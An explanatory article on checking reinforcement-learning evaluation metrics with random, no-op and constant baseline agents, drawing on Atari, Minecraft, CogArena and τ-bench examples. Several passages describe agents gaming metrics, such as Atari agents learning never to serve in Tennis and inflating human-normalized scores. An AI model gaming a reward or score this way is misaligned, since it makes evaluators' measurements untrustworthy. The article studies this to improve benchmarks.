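# Random and trivial baselines for validating evaluation metrics in reinforcement learning

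## What a trivial agent can show about a metric

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions, largely by trial and error. Researchers call the program an agent, and whatever it acts on (a maze, a video game, a web browser) its environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes their interaction as a loop in which the agent picks an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent picks its next action based on what it has observed so far. The rule for choosing these actions is the agent's policy. Many tasks consist of episodes, such as one play of a game or one trip through a maze, and each episode starts afresh.

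Along with the observations comes a number, the reward, and training changes the policy so that the agent collects more of it. The total over an episode is the return. Most definitions shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, by Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, uses a small maze as an example. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. An agent that reaches the goal on its tenth step gets a return of 0.95⁹, or about 0.63, while one that wanders until its fiftieth step gets about 0.08. Without the discount, both would get 1, and the return would not distinguish a short path from a long one.

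In this maze the designers want short paths, and the return measures short paths, so it can be used both to train the agent and to judge it. The match between goal and measure is usually less close, so it helps to distinguish three terms. The intended objective is what the designers want the agent to do, whether or not they can measure it directly. A proxy metric is a measurable quantity they use in its place. The reward is the number the agent trains on, which may or may not be the same as the metric. In the slides for their standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto ask whether a single number is an adequate notion of a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

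Success in some Minecraft tasks is hard to measure with a number. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes four tasks that have a short English description and no reward function. One is to make a waterfall and photograph it, and another is to build a house in the style of the surrounding village without damaging the village. Human judges watch pairs of videos and decide which player did better. Because this is slow and expensive, the researchers also use right mouse clicks as a proxy for blocks placed, and steps with a movement key held down as a proxy for distance travelled. People building a house clicked around 180 times per episode, but the click count doesn't show whether the house meets the brief. Milani and colleagues warn against training on these proxies because an agent can easily exploit them.

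Reward learning is another response to the same difficulty. A program infers a reward function from people's demonstrations of a task or from their preferences between pairs of attempts, and an agent then trains on that function as it would on a handwritten one.

### The test and its one-way logic

Researchers often cannot check a proxy metric against the intended objective, because nobody can measure that objective. They can still do a quick check with trivial agents, which act without regard to the task. For instance, a no-op agent takes no action, and a random agent draws each action from a fixed distribution. These agents lack the ability the metric is meant to measure. The researcher runs them through the task and compares the best score among them, called the floor of the metric, with the score of someone who can do the task. If the two scores are close, the metric does not distinguish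 having the ability from lacking it.

Suppose a simulated household robot must move twenty dishes from a table to a cupboard without breaking any. The figures below are invented.

| Candidate metric | No-op agent | Random agent | Competent person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of dishes unbroken at the end | 100% | 70% | 98% |
| Objects touched per minute | 0 | 31 | 12 |
| Share of dishes no longer on the table | 0% | 12% | 97% |

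The first metric, the share of dishes left unbroken, fails because an agent that does nothing breaks no dishes and scores 100%, above the person's 98%. A researcher who had tried only the random agent would have missed this, since its flailing arm smashes dishes and it scores only 70%. Objects touched per minute also fails, but here the random agent beats the person and the no-op agent scores zero. The share of dishes no longer on the table passes, because the trivial agents score at most 12% and the person scores 97%.

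The metric is still bad, because a robot that swept every dish onto the floor would score 100%. Trivial agents must score low on a valid metric, but their low scores aren't enough to show that it is valid. They only try ways of scoring that require no effort, and a trained agent may find others.

If a metric measures an ability, agents with the ability should outscore agents without it. Trivial agents lack the ability, so if they score as well as people, who have it, the metric does not measure it. Low scores for trivial agents do not show that the metric measures the ability, since many poor metrics also give low scores to an agent that does nothing.

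Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, as a hypothetical example shows. If half of all candidate metrics are sound, every sound one passes, and 70% of the unsound ones also pass, then the probability that a passing metric is sound is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.35), or about 59%. That is only slightly higher than the 50% before the test, whereas a failure would have lowered the probability to zero.

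In practice a failure is not quite that conclusive, because the person has to be competent and there have to be enough episodes. Patterson and colleagues stress that one run is a single sample from a distribution of performance, which may be skewed or have several peaks, so an average over a handful of runs can mislead. This applies to trivial agents as much as to trained ones.

Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied this test to real metrics in *CogArena*, a benchmark in which AI models take ten psychology experiments in a web browser, as online volunteers would. Each session receives three scores between 0 and 1. The completion score is the share of five checks passed, such as whether the session reached the end and whether at least 80% of the expected trials have data. The accuracy score places the agent within the spread of human results from the original studies, with 0.5 matching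 the average participant. The behavioural signature score covers statistical patterns that people reliably produce in a given experiment, such as choosing a gamble more often as its payoff rises. The researchers then ran each experiment ten times with an agent that presses a random valid key on every trial.

The random agent scored a perfect 1.000 on completion, while the best of the four main models reached 0.936. Completion therefore fails as a measure of ability, as Fernandez and colleagues themselves conclude, because a script that always presses some key will always finish. The random agent scored 0.159 on accuracy, well below the 0.5 that marks an average person, and 0.184 on signatures. The models averaged 0.345 and 0.490 on those two levels, counting only sessions with enough data to judge. Accuracy and signatures therefore pass, but only in the limited sense that the random agent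 scored below the models' average.

The completion score still has some use on its own. In 191 of the 233 sessions that failed a completion check, the model failed because it declared the experiment finished when it wasn't. But the score can mislead as part of a total. The benchmark's overall score weights completion at 0.15, accuracy at 0.35 and signatures at 0.50. With those weights, the random agent's three averages give it roughly 30 points out of 100, about half of them for completion. One of the four models, from Alibaba's Qwen family, averaged 26.4 over all its sessions. Without the random agent for comparison, a reader might take that as a sign of modest ability.

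### Negative controls

Laboratory scientists have long used a similar check. Alongside the real experiment, they run a version without the key ingredient, and if the effect still appears, something else is producing it. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) gives the example of a search for compounds that stop bacteria from growing a protective film. Some wells on the plate get a candidate compound, some get no compound and should show 0% inhibition, and some get an antibiotic known to work and should show 100%. If either kind of comparison well gives the wrong reading, the results for the candidates may not be reliable.

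The trivial agent corresponds to the well with no compound, and the competent person to the well with the known antibiotic. Both are needed, because a metric on which everybody scores zero would pass the check with the trivial agent and fail only the check with the competent person.

Hunter and colleagues also describe a study of brain stimulation and motor learning in which some control participants, who received no intervention, still showed a significant change in how accurately they responded. Any change in accuracy among the people who did receive stimulation therefore had to be interpreted with caution. Similarly, if a no-op agent gets a respectable score on a benchmark, other agents' scores on that benchmark call for caution.

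Epidemiologists adopted the idea for studies in which they cannot assign treatments, and Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010) popularized the name in that field with *Negative Controls*. A study of air pollution and deaths might check whether pollution is associated with deaths on the previous day, which it cannot have caused. An association would point to some other influence, such as the season. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) say that such a control must have no causal link to the thing under study and must be open to the same biases as the real comparison. They also advise researchers to state in advance what will count as a null result.

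Trivial agents meet the first condition unusually well. Anyone can read a five-line script and see that it has no method for tidying a kitchen, whereas an epidemiologist has to argue from the literature that a drug does not cause a disease. The second condition takes more care, because the trivial agent has to run in the same environment, with the same time limits and grading code, as the agents that the metric will later be used to evaluate. If a researcher works out the trivial agent's score on paper, or runs the agent through a separate, simpler program, a fault in the real grader will not show up.

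The one-way logic carries over too, and *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's concepts and caveats, gives a further reason for it: opposing biases can cancel and produce a near-null result. The same could happen with a benchmark. If a grader gives marks for leaving things alone, but a separate bug discards any submission with no actions, the no-op agent scores zero and both flaws stay hidden.

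### Known-groups validity

Psychologists arrived at a similar check because many of the things they wanted to measure, such as anxiety or an attitude, cannot be measured directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such a thing a construct, a postulated attribute that test performance is assumed to reflect. They argued that when no outside criterion is fully adequate, researchers have to validate the test indirectly, by asking whether its scores behave as they would expect from the construct. Designers of an agent face the same problem when nobody can measure the intended objective.

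One of Cronbach and Meehl's methods was to compare groups. Thurstone and Chave had checked their scale of attitudes toward the church by comparing church members with people who did not attend. A scale that merely reproduced attendance would be a poor measure of attitude, but Cronbach and Meehl wrote that finding no difference between the groups "would have seriously challenged the test". Researchers still use this method and now call it known-groups validity. *Tool for Nursing Acuity Measurement*, a study of a scale for how much nursing care patients need, predicted which hospital wards should score higher than others and named two stroke wards that should not differ.

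Trivial agents and competent people differ about as much as two groups can, so failing to separate them is strong evidence against a metric. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the metric is useful, because researchers mostly need metrics to compare trained agents with each other. Those agents differ less, and a metric that separates the extremes can still miss the differences between them.

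Milani and colleagues computed a skill rating from judges' verdicts in the Minecraft data. Two human experts scored 2.43 and 2.17, a baseline agent trained to imitate human players scored −0.32, and a random agent scored −1.35, which is the order one would hope for. The researchers also sorted the judges' written reasons for picking a winner by whether the tone was positive. The share of positive reasons was 92% when the winner was human, 65% when it was the imitation baseline, and 63% when it was the random agent. As a metric of skill, tone would therefore distinguish the random agent from people, but it would be almost useless for deciding whether training had achieved anything.

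Checks of this general kind are less common than one might expect. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a systematic review of 445 language model benchmarks, which found that slightly under half had no reported validation, by argument or evidence. Running a no-op agent would not have validated any of these benchmarks, but it might have shown that a few were unsound.

### The metric, the task and the training signal

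A high score from a trivial agent shows that something is wrong, but the fault can lie in more than one place. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two kinds of validity in benchmarks that ask an agent to complete whole tasks. Outcome validity means that a positive result from the grader indicates success at the task. Task validity means that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability being tested.

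Outcome validity fails when the grader passes an agent that has not done what the designers asked, so the metric is at fault. The unbroken dishes are an example, since the table is still covered in them. Task validity fails when the agent has done what the designers asked, but the task didn't require the ability it was meant to test. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) looked for this second fault in a set of classic control tasks. They generated large numbers of small neural networks with random parameters and scored each one without any training. These are not quite trivial agents, since a random network still responds to what it observes. Many of the networks scored well, and the researchers concluded that a few popular benchmarks are trivial. The scoring in such a case may be sound, but a good score on the task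 isn't evidence of learning.

The two faults can be hard to tell apart. τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, includes some requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable airline ticket. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They class this as a failure of task validity, because the empty agent passes without any knowledge of ticketing rules. One could equally blame the metric, because the designers wanted the agent to recognize the request as impossible and refuse it, which an empty response doesn't do. To decide, one can check whether the designers would accept what the trivial agent produced as a success. If they would, the task needs changing; otherwise, the grader does.

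A third possible cause is the training signal, which takes a different experiment to test. The researcher replaces the reward during training with a trivial one that carries no information about the task (zero everywhere, a constant, or random numbers) and keeps the metric, task, data, and learning algorithm the same. The researcher then compares the resulting agent's score with that of an agent trained on the real reward. This is a negative control in the strict laboratory sense, because it removes the key ingredient, the real reward, from training.

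If the two agents do equally well, the reward was not responsible for what they learned. The recorded behaviour they trained on may already have been good, or the model may have had the skill before training began. Any ranking of reward-learning methods that relies on the same set-up is therefore invalid, though the metric can still be sound, the task hard, and the agent as capable as its score suggests.

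## Choosing the trivial agents

A trivial agent exposes only the faults that its behaviour triggers. In the example of the robot and the dishes, the no-op agent and the random agent each exposed a bad metric that the other missed. It therefore makes sense to run several kinds of trivial agent, most of which take only a few lines of code.

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, describe a set that suits video games. Their platform, ALE for short, lets a program play games written for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The console's joystick has three positions on each of two axes, plus a button, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible actions. The game shows 60 frames a second. Alongside five learning agents, the researchers ran three kinds of trivial agent:

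- Random picks a random action on every frame.
- Const repeats one fixed action for the whole episode, with one policy for each action.
- Perturb takes a fixed action with probability 0.95 and otherwise acts uniformly at random, again with one policy for each action.

That makes 1 + 18 + 18 = 37 agents. For Const and Perturb, the researchers reported the score of the best policy in each game.

### Random, no-op and constant agents

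The uniform random agent gives every available action the same probability. It exposes metrics that reward activity for its own sake, such as the number of objects touched, and tasks that an agent can complete by acting at random. It is a poor test of anything that requires persistence, because its actions tend to cancel out. For example, a step left soon follows a step right, so the agent stays near where it began.

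The no-op agent exposes metrics that start high and can only fall, such as the share of dishes left unbroken, and graders that check only that nothing has changed. One of the 18 actions in ALE is to leave the joystick centred and the button unpressed, so Const includes a no-op agent. In Tennis, this agent scored higher than all the learning agents because it never served and so never lost a point.

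Other constant agents expose tasks in which one action is right nearly all the time. In Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a busy road, the best single action (Const) scored 21 while Random scored 0. A constant agent can get stuck, for instance by walking into a wall. The mostly constant agent (Perturb) fixes this by taking a few random actions, about three a second at ALE's settings. It exposes tasks that can be solved by repeating one action with occasional random changes. In Private Eye, neither Random nor Const scored above zero, but Perturb beat every learning agent.

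Constant answers are also a standard baseline for binary classifiers. Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023), in *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification*, prove that the Dutch Draw baseline is the best of all classifiers that ignore their input. The proof assumes that the examples are in random order and that their order does not affect the measure. In a game the order of actions matters, so the best policy that ignores the screen may be a long sequence of different actions, which is much harder to find.

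### The best of many trivial agents

In ALE, a learning agent had the top score in 40 of 55 games and a trivial agent in the other 15. Const won nine of those 15, Perturb four and Random two, so a researcher who had run only Random would have missed 13 of them.

Part of this gain is real, because some fixed actions suit some games and trying all 18 finds them. But the best of many scores would be higher than a typical one even if all the agents were equally bad, because scores vary by chance.

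Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, calculate the size of this effect for language models that answer multiple-choice questions. Researchers often try many prompts on the same questions and report the best result, so Yauney and Mimno compare that result with the best of equally many random guessers. Suppose each guesser answers n questions, and let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets at most k right. The probability that all t guessers get at most k right is F(k)ᵗ, so the best of them gets exactly k right with probability F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ. This gives

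expected best accuracy = (1/n) × Σ k [F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ], summed over k from 0 to n.

On 100 questions with two options each, a single random guesser has an expected accuracy of 0.5, and the best of ten has an expected accuracy of 0.575. With 1,000 questions, it takes more than 10,000 guessers to reach 0.575, because each guesser's accuracy tends to be closer to 0.5. Yauney and Mimno tested six small language models on 16 tasks, choosing the best of up to 200 prompts each time. Of 288 results, 255 beat a single guesser's expected accuracy, but 56 of those (22%) did not beat the best of as many guessers as there were prompts.

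The same thing happens with average scores over episodes. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that the highest of several unbiased averages is, in expectation, at least as high as the highest true mean, and usually higher. For example, suppose all 37 agents have a true mean score of 100, and their scores vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 50. If each agent plays 10 episodes, the highest average will typically be about 134. With 1,000 episodes each, it will be about 103. Van Hasselt also cites an upper limit on the bias for M agents:

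bias ≤ √( (M − 1)/M × sum of the variances of the M averages )

The limit is rather loose (95 in the ten-episode example), but it guarantees that the bias goes to zero as the number of episodes grows.

Overestimating the floor, the best trivial agent's score, can make a sound metric appear to fail. This error is serious because researchers have good reason to treat a failure as nearly conclusive. One remedy is to choose the best trivial agent on one set of episodes and measure its score on fresh ones. Van Hasselt proves that such estimates are not too high on average, though they are too low on average if a worse agent is sometimes chosen by luck, which is the safer error here.

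The right floor also depends on how the researcher obtained the trained agent's score. If it is the best of 20 runs, measured on the same episodes used to choose it, the score partly reflects luck. The fair comparison is then with the best of 20 random agents, as Yauney and Mimno propose, because that score reflects luck too. If the researcher has rescored the trained agent on fresh episodes, the best random agent also needs to be rescored on fresh episodes.

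### Random weight guessing

Oller and colleagues generate their untrained networks by random weight guessing. Unlike the agents described so far, each network computes its action from its observations, such as the angle of a pole.

The researchers used three network designs: one with no hidden layer, one with a single hidden layer of four units, and one with two such layers. For each design, they drew 10,000 sets of weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 and ran each network for 20 episodes, a total of 600,000 episodes per task. All five tasks together took under 20 hours on one machine.

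The table lists the best mean score among the 10,000 networks of each design, next to the score that counts as solving the task. Higher scores are better on every task.

| Task | Solved at | No hidden layer | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 90 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 96.1 |
| MountainCar | −110 | −120.2 | −137.7 | −123.3 |
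| Acrobot | −60 | −75.6 | −77.3 | −76.0 |
| Pendulum | −140 | −811.6 | −870.4 | −635.3 |

CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, is too easy because over 3% of the networks with no hidden layer solved it. If a fraction p of networks solve a task, a guesser needs 1/p attempts on average. For CartPole, that is at most about 33 attempts, and 100 attempts would succeed at least 95% of the time.

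The other tasks are harder to solve by random guessing. In MountainCarContinuous, where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, the best network passed the threshold, but 99.9% of networks with that design scored 73.5 or less, so finding a solution would take around a thousand guesses or more. In Pendulum, no network came close. These best scores are maxima over thousands of noisy averages, so they probably overstate the networks' performance somewhat.

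Oller and colleagues were more interested in the distribution of scores than in the maximum. They ranked the networks by mean score and looked at the shape of the curve. In CartPole the curve rises smoothly, which suggests that a learning algorithm can improve in small steps. In MountainCar the curve has a large plateau at the minimum score, so an algorithm has to explore widely before it gets any signal. The middle of the CartPole ranking is very noisy because many networks succeed from some starting positions and fail from others.

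### Memorised sequences and sticky actions

A trivial agent can also replay a memorised sequence of actions, which takes learning to find but no attention to the screen to run. If this agent scores well, the environment is too predictable. The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and ALE started every game in the same state, so the same actions always had the same result. An agent could therefore get a high score by replaying a list of actions, even though the benchmark was meant to test its ability to react to the game.

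*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2018) describes a learning algorithm called the Brute. It stores every sequence it has played as a tree, with a branch for each action. At the end of an episode, it works backwards through the steps and gives each one the highest total reward of any known continuation. Untried actions count as minus infinity, so in a deterministic game every stored value is a score that the Brute can get again. In the next episode it follows the best path so far, with an occasional random action to look for a better one.

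The Brute uses the game's score to search, so it is not a trivial agent, but it produces essentially a recorded sequence of actions. Machado and colleagues cite an earlier count in which it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy is called sticky actions. On every frame, the environment ignores the agent's chosen action with probability ς and repeats the previous action instead:

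executed action = chosen action, with probability 1 − ς; previous action, with probability ς

Machado and colleagues set ς, the probability that the environment repeats the previous action instead of taking the new one, to 0.25. A new action then takes effect on time in 75% of cases, one frame late in 19% and two frames late in 5%. An agent that watches the screen can adjust to these small delays, but an agent that replays a fixed list of actions cannot. If the list changes action 20 times, the chance that every change takes effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

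The first version of *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) gives scores with and without sticky actions after 50 million frames of training. DQN, in the last two columns, is an algorithm that uses a neural network to learn from the screen.

| Game | Brute, predictable | Brute, sticky | DQN, predictable | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
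| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With them, it lost at least 62% of its score in every game, while DQN lost at most 11%. The Brute's scores fell to roughly the level of the Random agent in Bellemare and colleagues' experiments. Adding sticky actions therefore separates the two kinds of agent without making the games much harder for an agent that reacts.

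Other ways of adding randomness work less well than sticky actions. Some researchers start each episode with a random number of no-ops, but this has no effect in Freeway, and games are still predictable after the no-ops end. Others replace some of the agent's actions with random ones, which can ruin careful play. In Q\*bert, for example, one wrong move can send the character off the edge of a pyramid. Sticky actions are less disruptive, because the agent can switch to a no-op before it reaches the edge and will probably stop in time. However, they don't affect constant agents, which always repeat their previous action anyway.

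*SMACv2* (2022) reports a similar test on SMAC, a benchmark in which teams of agents fight battles in the game StarCraft II. The researchers trained policies that could observe only the time step and which team member they controlled. On several maps these blind policies won as often as policies with full observations, and at least one of them learned to play well on all but four maps. The researchers then built a new version with random teams and starting positions and more realistic sight and attack ranges. No blind policy learned to play well on any of the new maps, including those where ordinary methods often won.

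Random starts were more effective here than in Atari, probably because a blind policy cannot adjust its actions to the start. The Brute stores observations along with actions, so it can keep a separate recording for each start.

### Agents that return everything

Benchmarks that ask for information also need a trivial agent that returns everything it can find. This agent exposes graders that check only whether the right answer appears somewhere in the response. Zhu and colleagues found that τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, grades 2% of its airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks this way against text from the database, so an agent that outputs the whole database passes all of them.

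These shares are small, but this agent would get full marks on a benchmark made up only of such tasks. The no-op agent would not reveal the fault, because an empty response does not contain the answer, and a random agent would almost never produce the right text. Zhu and colleagues advise designers to ensure that an agent cannot succeed by listing every possible answer.

### How design choices change a random agent

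Two researchers who both report a score for "a random agent" may have run different programs, for example because their agents chose from different sets of actions. Some actions have no effect, such as pushing the joystick down in Beam Rider. Suppose 12 of the 18 actions in some game do nothing and the other six each do something different. An agent that chooses uniformly among the 18 is idle two-thirds of the time. If the designer merges the 12 useless actions into a single no-op, the agent is idle only one-seventh of the time. ALE offers a reduced set of actions for each game, but Bellemare and colleagues did not use it in their experiments.

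The random agent in CogArena pressed only valid keys, which helped because an agent that pressed any key on the keyboard might not have finished every experiment.

A random agent's score also depends on how long it holds each action. Suppose a character moves one pixel left or right on every frame. If the agent draws a new direction each frame, the character will typically be about 17 pixels (√300) from its starting point after 300 frames, or five seconds. If the agent holds each direction for five frames, the distance is about 39 pixels, and for 15 frames it is about 67. In ALE, Random drew a new action on every frame while the learning agents chose one every five frames, so Random was at a disadvantage in any game that rewards covering ground. Sticky actions also make a random agent hold its actions for longer, so a researcher who turns them on has to measure the baseline again.

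If the agent can press several keys at once, researchers have to choose a probability for each key. If a door opens only after the agent holds the forward key for 20 steps in a row, an agent that presses the key with probability 0.5 at each step has about a one in a million chance of opening it on a given attempt. With probability 0.9, the chance is 12%. Perturb is itself a random agent with uneven probabilities, which raised the score in Freeway from 0 for Random to 22.5.

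Finally, a longer episode gives a random agent more chances to succeed by luck. If it has a 0.1% chance of reaching the goal on each step, it succeeds in about 10% of episodes that last 100 steps and 63% of those that last 1,000. For a no-op agent that earns a point for every second it survives, the time limit may determine the entire score. Bellemare and colleagues stopped every game after five minutes, or 18,000 frames. Without a limit, a game of Tennis in which the agent never serves could last forever.

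A sensible default is to give the random agent the same actions, hold length and time limit as the trained agents, and to report these settings with its score. If the right value for a setting is unclear, the researcher can try several and keep the best, as long as they count each one as another agent when correcting for luck.

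## Comparing trivial agents with human averages on game scores

Once researchers know the trivial agents' scores, they can compare them with a person's. Bellemare and colleagues did this for five Atari games, using a beginner who had never played an Atari 2600 game. They averaged the beginner's score over five episodes of each game.

| Game | Random | Const | Perturb | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
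| Asterix | 288 | 650 | 338 | 620 |
| Seaquest | 108 | 160 | 451 | 156 |
| Boxing | −1 | −25 | −10 | −2 |
| H.E.R.O. | 712 | 0 | 148 | 6,087 |
| Zaxxon | 0 | 0 | 2 | 820 |

In the first three games, at least one trivial agent beat the beginner. The one-point margin in Boxing and the four-point gap between Const and the beginner in Seaquest could easily be luck, because the human average comes from five episodes. Luck is a less likely explanation for Perturb's score of 451 in Seaquest, compared with the beginner's 156.

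Three of the five scores appear to fail the test, but the problem is the human reference score, which is the average score of the particular people whose play the researchers recorded. The test needs a competent person, and a first-time player isn't one. Bellemare and colleagues say that they were not aiming for accurate human benchmarks. They also ran a planning program that could try out moves on a copy of the game before making them. It scored 290,700 in Asterix, 5,132 in Seaquest and 100 in Boxing, so scores in these games can separate good play from bad.

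### Scoring well by refusing to play

In three other games, Double Dunk (a basketball game), Journey Escape and Tennis, the problem is the game's own score. An agent can avoid losing points by not playing, so the no-op agent beat every learning agent in all three.

| Game | No-op agent | Random | Best learning agent | Planning program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Dunk | 0 | −15.6 | −13.1 | 24.0 |
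| Journey Escape | 0 | −18,202 | −8,441 | 7,683 |
| Tennis | 0 | −24.0 | −0.1 | 2.8 |

The last column shows that good play beats refusing to play. But a learning agent starts out acting more or less at random, and in these games random play brings mostly penalties. The agent can therefore learn to avoid penalties long before it learns to win a point. All five learning agents in Tennis finished between −0.2 and −0.1, which suggests they learned to do almost nothing. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes the same outcome in later work, where agents effectively learn not to serve.

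No designer would count refusing to serve as playing tennis. The score is a poor measure of playing ability in these games, at least near zero, and comparing agents with a better human player would not change that.

### The human-normalized score

Atari scores range from single digits to millions, so averaging raw scores across games would let a few games decide the result. Most researchers rescale them first. The human-normalized score puts the random agent at 0% and the human reference score at 100%:

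human-normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, list the random and human values for 57 games. Their agent, also called Agent57, was the first trained by deep reinforcement learning to beat the human value in all 57. In Tennis, the random agent has −23.8 and the human −8.3. An agent that never serves scores 0, which gives

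(0 + 23.8) / (−8.3 + 23.8) = 23.8 / 15.5 ≈ 154%

In Double Dunk, a basketball game, the random agent scores −18.6 and the human average is −16.4. An agent that does nothing scores 0, which normalizes to 18.6 / 2.2, or about 845%, where 100% is the human average. The same agent gets about 150% in Tennis.

The formula goes wrong here because the recorded human players lost points on average. In Pitfall!, random play also loses points (−229.4), but the human value is 6,463.7, so a score of 0 converts to only 3.4%.

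Published agents have also been credited with beating humans on scores near zero. *An Entropy Regularization Free Mechanism for Policy-based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2021) tabulates results for several well-known algorithms. Rainbow, which adds six improvements to DQN, scored 0 in Tennis and −0.3 in Double Dunk, giving human-normalized scores of 154% and 832%. IMPALA, an algorithm for large-scale training, scored 0.55 and −0.33, giving 157% and 830%. MuZero, which plans with a learned model of the game, scored 0.00 in Tennis, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues count that among the 51 games in which it beat the human value. A score near zero doesn't prove that an agent avoided playing, since it might win as many points as it loses, but avoidance is the more likely explanation for an average of exactly 0.00.

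Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also report a capped version of the score, which limits each game's result to between 0% and 100%. They prefer it for judging general ability, because a huge score in one game can't make up for failure in another. In Tennis, however, the cap removes the remaining difference between refusing and winning. Agent57 scored 23.84, close to the highest in the table, and MuZero scored 0.00, yet both get 100%.

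Double Dunk matters beyond its own row in the table. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, looked for a small set of games that would predict an algorithm's median score on the full benchmark, since running all 57 is expensive. Double Dunk is one of the five they chose. Their formula takes the human-normalized score s of each game, as a percentage, and combines the five as

log₁₀(1 + estimate) = sum of weight × log₁₀(1 + s)

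with negative scores set to zero. Double Dunk has a weight of 0.0679. An agent that refuses to play it has s = 845, which multiplies (1 + estimate) by 846^0.0679, or about 1.58, compared with an agent at the random level. An agent that wins 24 to nothing has s = 1,936 and multiplies it by about 1.67. Refusing to play therefore earns most of the benefit of playing perfectly.

### Six games in which a trivial agent beats the human value

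The human scores in *Agent57* are much higher than the beginner's scores from 2013. They are 8,503 in Asterix and 42,055 in Seaquest, and no trivial agent comes near either. Bellemare and colleagues' 2013 results share 51 games with *Agent57*. In Skiing, the random agent scores 0 in one and −17,098 in the other, so the two evidently use different scales. A trivial agent still beats the human score in six of the other 50 games.

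| Game | Best trivial agent | Its score | Human value | Human-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Random | 33,058 | 29,028 | 125% |
| Centipede | Const | 16,527 | 12,017 | 145% |
| Double Dunk | No-op | 0 | −16.4 | 845% |
| Robotank | Const | 17.0 | 11.9 | 153% |
| Tennis | No-op | 0 | −8.3 | 154% |
| Video Pinball | Random | 20,021 | 17,668 | 113% |

This comparison is rough because the settings differ. The trivial agents played for at most five minutes, while Agent57 could play for 30. The random starts in later experiments might also change the score of a fixed action. Const is also the best of 18 fixed actions. Even so, a score slightly above 100% in these games is poor evidence of skill. In Centipede, for example, an agent at 120% would have scored higher than the recorded human but lower than a program that repeats one action.

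The test also misses some games in which a trivial agent comes close to the human average. Perturb's score of 22.5 in Freeway comes to 76%, and the best constant action's score of −1.0 in Ice Hockey comes to 84%. A researcher who saw either percentage for a trained agent would probably conclude that it had learned a lot.

### The zero in Video Pinball

Video Pinball is in the table above partly because the random agent's score was apparently recorded incorrectly. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues list it as 0, but the random agent averaged 20,021 in the 2013 experiments.

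The average of 0 in Video Pinball is almost certainly an error. Some disagreement between the two sources is normal. Random scored 33,058 in Atlantis in 2013 and 12,850 in the later table, and in Alien the figures are 102 and 228. But an agent would have to practically never score to average exactly 0, and in 2013 even the best constant action got 705 points in Video Pinball, while Perturb got 9,528. A change in how ALE reads the score may explain the gap in Skiing, but the scale does not seem to have changed in Video Pinball, because the human value of 17,668 is close to the scores that agents got in 2013.

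Correcting it makes the result worse. If a researcher replaces the 0 with 20,021 and keeps the human value, the denominator becomes

17,668 − 20,021 = −2,353

and the scale turns upside down. The random agent still gets 0% and the human 100%, but now lower scores earn higher percentages. The constant agent with 705 points gets 821%. Agent57, which scored 992,341, gets about −41,300%.

This problem affects any game in which the random agent outscores the recorded human, and the only sign of it is a strange-looking result. With the erroneous 0, the results look ordinary, which may be why the value has survived. Video Pinball's score can still be informative, since Agent57 got about 50 times as many points as random play. But the human value adds nothing, because it does not mark a level of skill above pressing buttons at random.

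The same 0 appears in Xiao and colleagues and in Aitchison and colleagues, but both credit the *Agent57* table for their values, so they don't independently confirm it. Copying can also introduce errors. Xiao and colleagues list the random agent's Battle Zone score as 236 instead of the original 2,360, so an agent that scored 2,360 would get about 6% on their scale instead of 0%.

### Who the human was

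The papers that use these values disagree about whether they came from a beginner or a professional. Toromanoff and colleagues call the usual reference a beginner and trace it to the 2015 paper on DQN. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, credit the same paper but describe the human as a professional. Aitchison and colleagues print the same human values for the games that Lu and colleagues use, and state that these values differ from the professional scores in the 2015 paper.

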